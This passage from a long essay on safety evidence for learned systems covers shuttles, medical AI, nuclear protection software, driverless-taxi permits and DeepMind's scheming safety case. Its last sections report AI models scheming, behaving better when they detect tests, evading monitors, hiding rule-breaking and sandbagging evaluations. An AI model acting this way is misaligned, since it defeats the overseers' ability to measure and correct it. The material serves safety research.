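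As with Zoox's exemption, the cap limits the damage from a bad approval but slows the collection of evidence. If the shuttle's maker registered 1,500 shuttles at the start of every year and ran each for 3,000 hours a year, it would not reach the 30 million hours it needs until early in the fourth year.

The Commission had planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that new rules took effect in March 2026 and removed the production cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. This domain is close to the narrowest available, because the car moves slowly around a car park and can stop almost anywhere.

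### Limits on change in medicine

Medical regulators also worry that the version a company sells later may differ from the one it tested. Many AI devices use a locked algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input and does not keep learning from patients. Locking keeps the test evidence relevant for longer, because the hospital uses the same version that the company tested. But a company that finds a weakness may need a new FDA authorisation before fixing it.

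The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. A company describes future changes in its first application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This could be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). A plan has to cover the changes themselves, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

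For example, a company might make software that flags bleeding in brain scans, with a plan that lets it retrain the software on images from new scanners. The FDA only has to believe that a bad version would fail the test in the plan and that the company would then not release it. This is a much smaller claim than that every future version will be good, and an inspector can check whether the company ran the test.

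The plan then depends on how good the test is. If the test uses 300 scans that show bleeding and the software finds the bleeding in 95% of them, the true rate could easily be 2.5 percentage points higher or lower, so a slightly worse version can pass. If the plan compares each version only with the one before, small losses over ten versions can add up to a large one. A sound plan would hold every version to the same fixed standard.

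### Leaving the domain unnoticed

A limit protects people only if something enforces it. A clock and a speedometer can enforce the shuttle's daylight and speed limits without relying on the neural network, but a rule against driving in fog is harder to enforce.

Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in a million in clear weather, which is the most it may miss, and one in a hundred in fog. The campus has fog for 1% of the shuttle's operating hours, and the shuttle fails to recognise it 1% of the time. The shuttle therefore spends one hour in 10,000 outside its domain without anyone noticing. Those hours add 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one missed pedestrian per million, which is as many as all the other hours combined and brings the total to twice the limit.

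A system may not detect that it has left the conditions it was approved for. Zoox, for example, recalled vehicles that might not detect the heavy smoke that its permission required them to avoid. No sensor can detect when pedestrians look unlike those in the training pictures. Researchers have developed programs that try to flag unfamiliar inputs, but many of these are themselves machine-learned, and their developers would have to show how often they miss something. Even a locked medical algorithm, which doesn't change, can end up outside its approved conditions if the hospital replaces its scanner.

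Conventional software fails in this way too. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) report in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a study for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, that many so-called software failures happened only when a program reached a state its designers had never meant it to handle. The designers had often judged, from their engineering knowledge, that certain combinations of inputs could not occur.

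One example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, and the guidance computer shut down when the software tried to store a number too big for the space available. The backup computer had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same program on the same inputs.

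### Sizewell B's two protection systems

A backup is worth much more if it fails for different reasons than the main system. Britain's nuclear inspectors had to decide how much more for Sizewell B, a power station in Suffolk that started up in 1995. Its protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements such as temperature or pressure pass a set limit.

In the design for the Sizewell B nuclear plant, a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1989). A minister later told Parliament that the inspectors would not consent to the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

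The Independent reported the British Computer Society's view that the Sizewell B protection program, at 100,000 lines, was too long and complex to be completely reliable. The society suggested upgrading the hardwired system instead. The usual ways of estimating reliability didn't work for software, so the inspectors developed what *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) calls a "special case procedure". In its current form, the developers show that they followed good practice at every stage, and people independent of the supplier then search the finished program for faults.

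Nuclear Electric did not have to show that the software was nearly perfect. For the most frequent faults, the two systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, gives the typical split as 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* puts the claim for the software alone at 1 in 10,000. With the hardwired system as backup, the software could therefore fail ten times as often and the plant would still meet its target.

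Each test of the Sizewell B software lasted about five minutes, according to Littlewood and colleagues. A single test rig would therefore need to run for 16 days without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, and for 160 days to support 1 in 10,000. Supporting 1 in ten million would take more than four centuries of failure-free testing. Because the plant had a hardwired backup, the engineers did not have to prove that the software met this last figure.

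Even so, Littlewood and colleagues called recent British experience of approving the software "very expensive", given the "rather modest integrity" that the inspectors eventually accepted.

### Claim limits

The inspectors now apply a general claim limit, the highest reliability they will credit to a component, whatever its maker asserts. ONR still sets it at one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system, though it accepts that better techniques might one day justify a stronger claim. Without a strong justification, an inspector should assume that the system fails in about three of every ten demands.

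The guide also warns against combining small reliability claims from several systems. If five computer systems each fail once in ten demands, and their failures are independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 demands. But where these are only supporting systems, ONR expects the combined claim to be no better than about one in ten, because a shared software fault is so hard to rule out. A company that wants to claim more should expect to justify each one as a full safety system.

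A learned component would do badly under these rules. To get more credit than the starting figure, a company has to offer evidence such as source code analysis and tests against a specification, but an inspector can learn little about a neural network from these. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues already advised against neural networks where high integrity was needed. If an inspector assumed that the shuttle's detector failed three times in ten, the backup could fail only about three times in a million for the pair to meet the limit, so the maker would in effect be writing a safety case for the backup.

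The claim limit became a problem for EDF and AREVA, two French companies, in 2009 with the UK EPR, a reactor that relied on two computer-based systems. They claimed failure rates of 1 in 100,000 for one system and 1 in 10,000 for the other, and so 1 in a billion for both failing together, a hundred times lower than the claim for Sizewell B. HSE thought the figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The same company had originally developed both systems, and less important equipment could send signals that affected more important equipment.

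The companies could not easily adopt more believable figures, because their own study showed that these would push the estimated risk close to HSE's limits or past them. They responded by proposing to lower their claims, make communication one-way and add a backup without computers. HSE had pointed out that Olkiluoto 3, a reactor in Finland, already had a hardware backup, which suggested that adding one was practicable. In a more recent assessment of another design, ONR again treated hardwired protection as good practice. In that design, the hardwired system has a higher safety class than the computer system it backs up.

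### Darlington's inspection

Canada's regulator accepted greater reliance on software than Britain's did. The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, which came into service in 1990, was the first in the country to rely on software alone to determine when to shut down a reactor. Lawford and Wassyng describe its two shutdown systems as watchdogs, separate from the computer that runs the reactor. The two systems use different hardware and programming languages, come from different teams and stop the reactor in different ways. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* gives their size as 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal.

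By 1987, the regulator had concerns about the software but no agreed way to resolve them. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* reports that officials were unsure how to judge whether the software would work correctly, or whether it would stay correct as engineers maintained it. David Parnas, a computer scientist advising them, suggested that someone write down what the software should do, without looking at the existing code.

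The engineers did this in tables that set out the possible conditions and the correct response to each. Other engineers made matching tables of what the code actually did, so that reviewers could compare the two. The station's owner, Ontario Hydro, then took the regulator through the results. Officials concluded that the software was safe to use, but that Ontario Hydro should redesign it to make it easier to maintain. During the redesign, engineers formally verified the design of each computer that makes the shutdown decision.

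The regulator let the station open because the inspection supported the claim that this version of the software was safe. The inspection gave much less assurance about later versions, because code that engineers find hard to follow is hard to change safely. The regulator therefore asked for a redesign, which dealt with that risk without keeping the station shut in the meantime.

Darlington is the best precedent for a regulator that starts without an assurance method and gets one in time. The work was slow, and *Lessons Learned* calls it "successful but painful". It was possible because the software was fairly small and people could state the right response to every condition. The shuttle's maker can't fill in a table of right responses to photographs, for the same reason it can't write the requirements needed under DO-178C.

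### When two systems fail together

Darlington also relied on two software systems being different enough from each other. According to ONR, proving this remains an "open question despite significant research". ONR may accept two diverse computer systems as a special case, but it normally expects one of the two to use simple hardware.

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any solid object. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases (1,000 × 1,000). That is the rate the shuttle needs, and the maker could support each one-in-1,000 figure separately with about 3,000 test pedestrians.

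If a tenth of each system's misses have a cause that also defeats the other system, these shared misses happen once in 10,000 cases. The remaining misses coincide by chance in 0.0009 × 0.0009 of cases, which is less than one in a million, so the shuttle misses about one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times the allowed rate. In general, if each system fails with probability p and a fraction β of its failures are shared, the probability that both fail is βp + ((1 − β)p)².

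| Share of failures in common | Both systems fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even if only one failure in a thousand is shared, the risk doubles. Improving the individual systems reduces this risk slowly. If each missed only one pedestrian in 10,000 but a tenth of the misses were still shared, the pair would miss one in 100,000. Adding a third system with the same weakness would not help.

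Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, found that failures with a common cause, rather than random ones, limited the reliability they could claim for the system. If a tenth of the hardwired system's failures had also affected the software, the two would have failed together about once in 100,000 demands instead of once in ten million. Littlewood and colleagues call claims of extreme reliability "not believable" when they depend on two software systems being completely independent.

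Testing the two sensors together is no more practical, because showing that both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million again takes 3 million pedestrians. The maker has to argue from how the systems work. A laser scanner measures distance and needs no training pictures, so an unusual poncho won't make it miss someone. But a parked van hides a child from both sensors, and mud thrown up by a lorry can cover both. An engineer can list these causes of shared failure and deal with many of them, which nobody can do for failures inside the neural network.

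### A monitor that can take over

Run-time assurance uses a simple system to supervise a learned controller. The learned controller normally drives the vehicle. A monitor that engineers have verified by conventional methods checks a few measurements many times a second and hands control to a simple backup if the vehicle gets too close to danger. Darlington's watchdogs supervise the computer that runs the reactor in much the same way. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a version that supervises the human pilot. It compares the flight path with a map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent.

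The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. For the shuttle, the stopping-distance formula determines when the monitor must brake. At 20 km/h, that is when a solid object is about 4.2 metres ahead, plus a margin for measurement error. If the monitor waited until 3 metres, the shuttle would hit the object even if the brakes worked perfectly. The proof must show that the backup can keep the vehicle safe in every situation where the monitor might hand over control. The engineer can complete this proof without knowing anything about the neural network, so the proof stays valid however often the maker retrains the network.

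A simpler backup works less well when only the learned component can recognise the danger. A monitor that gets its list of pedestrians from the detector will let a shuttle drive straight at a person the detector missed. A laser scanner avoids this problem because it detects obstacles without identifying them, but it will also stop the shuttle for a cardboard box.

On a campus, needless braking is a nuisance. At 130 km/h, the monitor would have to react to objects 138 metres away, and braking hard for a cardboard box could itself cause a crash. The monitor would then need to tell a box from a child, which would probably require another neural network. Backups are therefore easiest to justify where the operational design domain is already narrow.

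### Somewhere safe to stop

False alarms matter because stopping is not always harmless. Littlewood and colleagues count unnecessary reactor shutdowns as a safety issue, though a smaller one than failing to shut down. A reactor is still a good candidate for a backup. Instruments can measure the limits on temperature and pressure, and shutting down is nearly always the right response when something is wrong. (It isn't a complete one, because the fuel still needs cooling. At Fukushima, the reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, and then the tsunami knocked out the power for the cooling systems.)

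Lane keeping has a weaker fallback. When the system reaches the edge of its domain, it prompts the driver to take over and allows at least ten seconds for a response. In ten seconds the car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h or 361 metres at 130 km/h, and the system has to keep driving safely throughout. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, possibly in a lane of moving traffic. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be able to keep it flying.

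Limits and backups can replace proof about a learned component when someone can check the boundary without relying on that component, and when the system can do something safe on reaching it. The campus shuttle meets both conditions reasonably well if it has a laser scanner and moves slowly. The developer of a frontier model often has a safe fallback, because the service can decline to answer. But when a classifier guards the model, another neural network sets the boundary.

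## Does releasing in stages supply the missing evidence?

Limits and backups reduce what a maker has to prove before release. In a staged release, the maker collects some of the proof afterwards, from real use. It puts a few units into service, watches what happens, and then either adds more or stops.

Releasing a system in small numbers, as with Zoox's exemption, limits the harm if the system is bad, but only observing how it performs can justify releasing more. If nobody studies the results of the first stage, the maker starts the second knowing no more than before and has only delayed the full risk.

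### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the campus shuttle's maker runs one shuttle for 1,000 hours with an attendant on board and counts how often the attendant has to brake to avoid hitting somebody. The maker agrees beforehand to halt the release if this happens more than twice. A shuttle that needs the attendant to brake like this once per 1,000 hours on average still has an 8% chance of failing the trial, and one that needs it five times has a 12% chance of passing.

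Those odds hold only if the maker sticks to the plan. If it can dismiss one failed trial because of unusual weather and run another, the worse shuttle's chance of passing rises to 23%. The maker therefore has to choose its metric (emergency braking by the attendant) and its sample (1,000 hours in term time, when the paths are busy) before the first passenger boards. It also needs a stop rule, a condition set in advance for halting or reversing the release. Somebody has to apply that rule, preferably a person who doesn't lose money when the shuttle stops.

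Even a very dangerous shuttle would probably kill nobody in 1,000 hours, so the maker can't use deaths as the metric. It has to count something more common and argue that this predicts deaths. The trial doesn't supply that argument, so the maker still needs part of a safety case. Each stage completed without incident also justifies only a modest extension, as the mathematics of growing confidence showed.

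### California's permits

California has the longest-running system of this kind for driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, while the CPUC checks the company's plan for looking after passengers, including how they find the right car and get help during a ride.

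California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. With the first permit, a company can test on any public road in the state, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*. For the other two, it must name the places and conditions in which its vehicles will operate. The CPUC has matching pilot programmes, in which rides are free, and deployment programmes, in which the company can charge.

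In April 2026, the DMV adopted stricter rules. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that companies must now go through the three steps in order. A car must cover at least 100,000 miles, and a heavy lorry at least a million, before driverless commercial service. The company must also submit a safety case, which the DMV can evaluate with outside help. The test is still whether the vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

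The mileage requirement is small. Based on the national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used in their estimates, a car ten times as likely as a human driver to injure someone would have about a 46% chance of covering 100,000 miles without an injury. The DMV also collects reports of hard braking and stranded vehicles from the tests. These events should be common enough to be informative over that distance, but the DMV has not published how many of either would fail an applicant.

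California DMV's new rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, list seven changes that require a company to get new approval. They include new areas, new types of road, different hours, a new vehicle model and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. For a car, each application requires 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case. The list does not include a bigger fleet or a new version of the driving software. A company could therefore expand its fleet tenfold in the same city without moving up a stage, even though a staged release is supposed to control exposure.

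The new rules do close a gap in the state's crash reporting. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, noted that the DMV required companies to report crashes during testing but not after deployment, so the state's own reporting became weaker just as the fleets grew. Federal rules have required crash reports in both phases since 2021. Companies in commercial service must now send the DMV their crash reports, plus quarterly figures on miles driven and vehicles stranded.

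Heavy lorries, which California used to exclude, are now at the first stage. Dnistran reports in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that two companies have permits to test them with a safety driver at the wheel.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018, according to *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (Billington, 2018). In February 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let it charge for rides with a safety driver. Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) reports that its cars could drive at up to 65 mph at any time of day, but not in heavy fog or rain. Waymo could not charge for rides without a driver until August 2023, nearly five years after it received the driverless testing permit.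 It has since expanded three times.

| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Part of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

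Waymo's latest expansion includes Sacramento and San Diego, and the company has promised to proceed gradually, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). The pauses between expansions gave Waymo time to build up the crash record described earlier. The latest expansion is harder to learn from because it added a new vehicle, the Ojai, along with the new areas. If crashes increase, investigators will have to separate the effects of the two.

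A month after the DMV approved that step, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day. By about 5 pm, the cars were sending so many requests that the assistants took longer to reply. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service an hour later. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though it said not all of them were related to dark signals.

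A trial with ten cars would probably not have revealed this problem. The requests usually arrive at different times, so a small team can keep up. The team falls behind only when hundreds of cars run into the same difficulty at once.

San Diego's transit authority then objected to the expansion, partly because stalled cars might block its trolley tracks. CPUC staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, since road safety is the DMV's responsibility. They asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption, and approved the expansion after Waymo answered. The DMV could have restricted Waymo's permit at any time. But the new evidence had arrived after the DMV's decision, and the CPUC, which was still considering the expansion, could not rule on how the cars drive.

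### Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, began paid driverless service before Waymo did. From June 2022, it could charge for rides in part of San Francisco, at night and at up to 30 mph. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, thevergenews reported. John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted, had been Cruise's general counsel. The city had asked the CPUC to make the companies meet safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

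Eight days after the vote, following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before stopping again. The woman survived with serious injuries.

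The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over to clear the road. Pulling over was a safety measure, and California's rules require much the same when a car's automated system fails.

Cruise briefed officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated those briefings, and Cruise (2024) filed its report with the CPUC. More than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, had by then been told about the dragging. What each audience was shown differed a good deal:

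| Audience | What Cruise first showed |
|---|---|
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA | Video over a poor connection, then a full copy within hours |
| DMV | Disputed; it received a full copy on 13 October |
| CPUC | No video; Cruise staff say it declined the offer |
| Press | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman |

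The DMV maintains that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise's staff remember playing the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that they had played it all, or tried to, but a forensic review could not determine which version the DMV saw. Either way, the staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at that meeting.

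On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash, and that Cruise's silence had made it harder for the department to judge them. The company could still test with safety drivers. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

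The law firm Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators, Fortune (2024) reported. The firm did not conclude that Cruise had misled regulators on purpose, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). That finding deserves some caution, since the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and didn't interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the CPUC $112,500.

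These penalties came to about $2.1 million, trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. The taxi service never reopened, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

### What failed and what worked

California was able to reverse the release of Cruise's driverless cars. The DMV took every one in the state off the road with a single order, without waiting for a hearing, and sent the company back to testing with safety drivers. However, the CPUC acknowledges in its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which commissioners could vote on from October, that its rules set out no clear process for restoring a suspended passenger permit. Under the proposal, staff would restore the permit once the DMV had restored its own and the company had shown that the problem was solved.

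Observation failed because the DMV depended on Cruise's account of the crash. It found out what was missing from that account only because another agency happened to know. There was also no stop rule, so the driverless cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the crash while officials decided what to do. The DMV had the full video for the last 11 of those days.

The August approval was also a poor example of staging, because the CPUC greatly increased the permitted exposure without making the increase depend on how the cars had driven so far. It left the DMV to assess their driving, and the DMV had to ask for a smaller fleet the following week.

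However, more test miles would not have found the fault. In its recall, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so the chance of seeing one in 100,000 miles is between 0.1% and 1%. Wide release exposed the fault when a pedestrian was hurt. Releasing in stages can stop such a fault from hurting a second person, but only if somebody reports the first case fully.

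The 2026 rules deal with some of this. The DMV can now suspend a permit for misleading information in any submission and demand records of an incident at short notice. It can also order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or the return of safety drivers, without suspending the whole service. Since July, police have been able to issue notices when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, which gives the DMV a source of information outside the company.

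The rules require a car's recorder to keep at least 30 seconds of data from before a collision, but they set no minimum for data from after it. This gap is hard to understand, given that the dragging in the Cruise case happened after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage if it knows there is something to look for.

### Britain's pilots

Britain plans to let companies carry passengers in automated vehicles before its full approval system is ready. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that system to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also creates a separate permit for automated passenger services, which can cover vehicles still on trial. In June 2025, the government brought the start of pilots of these services forward to spring 2026. It planned to put the rest of the Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

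A permit lasts at most five years, and its holder must publish reports on the service. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent, which in London is Transport for London. California's cities have no such veto. Requiring local consent gives a say to the people who deal with stalled cars, but a council may know little about software and may want to protect taxi drivers.

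For the full system, the Act provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for an approved company to withhold important safety information. Both would have helped in the Cruise case. The government would learn more from the pilots if it applied similar duties to them from the start, because unknown faults are most likely to show up first in a pilot.

### Harms that a stage can't catch

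Releasing in stages provides useful evidence if the harm is visible, appears quickly, is small when the release is small, and stops when the release stops. Minor collisions between slow shuttles meet all four conditions, but many other harms don't.

Suppose a hospital tries out a program that reads scans, and the program misses more tumours than a radiologist would. The hospital notices nothing unusual, because the patients go home believing they are well. To find the missed tumours, it would have to pay someone to reread the scans, and a trial without this check may look like a success.

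The banned carcinogen 2-naphthylamine can cause bladder cancer decades after a worker breathes it in. A factory could have introduced it in one workshop, watched the workers' health for a year, found no harm and expanded its use.

A frontier model that helped someone make a contagious pathogen would fail the condition about size. Releasing the model to 1,000 people instead of ten million makes it less likely that one of them will try, but would not make the outbreak smaller if one succeeded. Choosing the first users carefully, as Anthropic did in its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, lowers the probability further but not the severity. Waymo's stalled cars were the opposite case, because the problem hardly exists until the fleet is large. Millions of copies of a model responding to the same event could cause a similar problem, which an early trial would not reveal.

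Finally, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, because other people have copies. It can still watch for harm and write a stop rule, but it cannot enforce the rule on those copies. If the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own service, it can shut off access within minutes, though it cannot take back outputs that users have already received.

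## Has anyone built an accepted safety case for a frontier model?

If a staged release would not limit the harm, as with an engineered outbreak, the developer has to argue before release that the harm won't happen. Developers have tried three types of argument: that the model is not capable of causing the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model has no tendency to cause it.

### Three types of argument

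The easiest safety argument to make is that a model is unable to cause serious harm. If it cannot explain how to make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter who asks or how. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions, and lower alert thresholds as an early warning. If a model tests below the critical levels, the company treats it as safe enough to release.

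Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that this argument needs harder tests as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in the company's original hacking benchmark, so that benchmark is now nearly useless as evidence of inability. The model completed none of the 13 problems in a newer, harder set. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

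The company at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis persuaded it that the model had not, and it then revised its method to focus on expected real-world harm rather than capability alone. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. The revision may well be an improvement, since knowing biology is different from being able to make a weapon. But outsiders can't tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the new method.

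Once a model is capable of the harm, the developer can argue that safeguards prevent it. These include training the model to refuse, detecting jailbreaks and banning accounts. The main evidence is that hired attackers failed to get past them, but attackers with more time or skill might succeed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also takes marginal risk into account. Releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is as capable and less well protected. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses it, they can all weaken their safeguards to match those of the least careful developer.

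The third argument is about what the model tends to do. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In that work, extra training cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the scenarios did more to provoke them.

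Such figures are hard to convert into a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour probably overstate that rate, but Gemini sometimes detected that it was being tested and then usually behaved more safely, which would make the figures too low.

Developers can combine these arguments. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own model, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was weak at complex deception and had no consistent dangerous goals. The company also relied on monitoring. It admitted that it lacked high confidence in its tests of the model's deceptive abilities.

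### DeepMind's scheming case

The fullest published attempt is an inability argument. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. This let them avoid the harder task of showing that the model's goals were good.

Google DeepMind describes three ways a scheming model could cause severe harm: by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The company argues that any of these would require basic situational awareness, meaning that the model can discover and use facts about the setting it runs in, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

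The team then used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. In one stealth test, the model had to hide evidence that it had broken a rule. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring program would miss it. In most of the awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file.

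Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the awareness tests and did poorly on the stealth tests that required the most concealment. The team expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months. Each first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they would not influence one another. The team then checked the logic step by step, made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-arguments. The reviewers tried to show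 that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural wish to show that it was safe. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what the claim covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

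The reviewers also criticized the comparison with employees. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. The Knight loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could answer that the outage was an accident and its argument was about scheming, but its main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and the reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate.

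The test results gave less support than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, and two others counted slightly against the claim. The reviewers rated the support for each step:

| Step in the argument | Support from the evidence |
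|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse on them than humans | Moderate |
| It therefore lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderate |
| It therefore lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

DeepMind's conclusion holds if the model really has either of the two inabilities, but having two gives less protection if both findings could be wrong for the same reason. A model could make both wrong by deliberately failing both sets of tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each finding has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both findings are wrong 4% of the time. If half of each 20% comes from a shared cause such as sandbagging, both are wrong 11% of the time,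 by the same formula as for the shuttle's two sensors. DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a weakness, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

The tests were also limited to the language model. The reviewers outlined a plausible system for internal use with eleven components, including memory, software tools, monitors and human supervisors. Some of these could supply what the model lacks. For example, an engineer might paste the network plan into the model's instructions, so the model wouldn't need to work out where it is running.

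Finally, DeepMind's argument would go out of date as models got better at situational awareness and planning, which DeepMind and other developers try to improve because they make models more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and for admitting many of its weaknesses. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind. That is fair, and most developers have published less for outsiders to assess.

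### Did the case affect the release?

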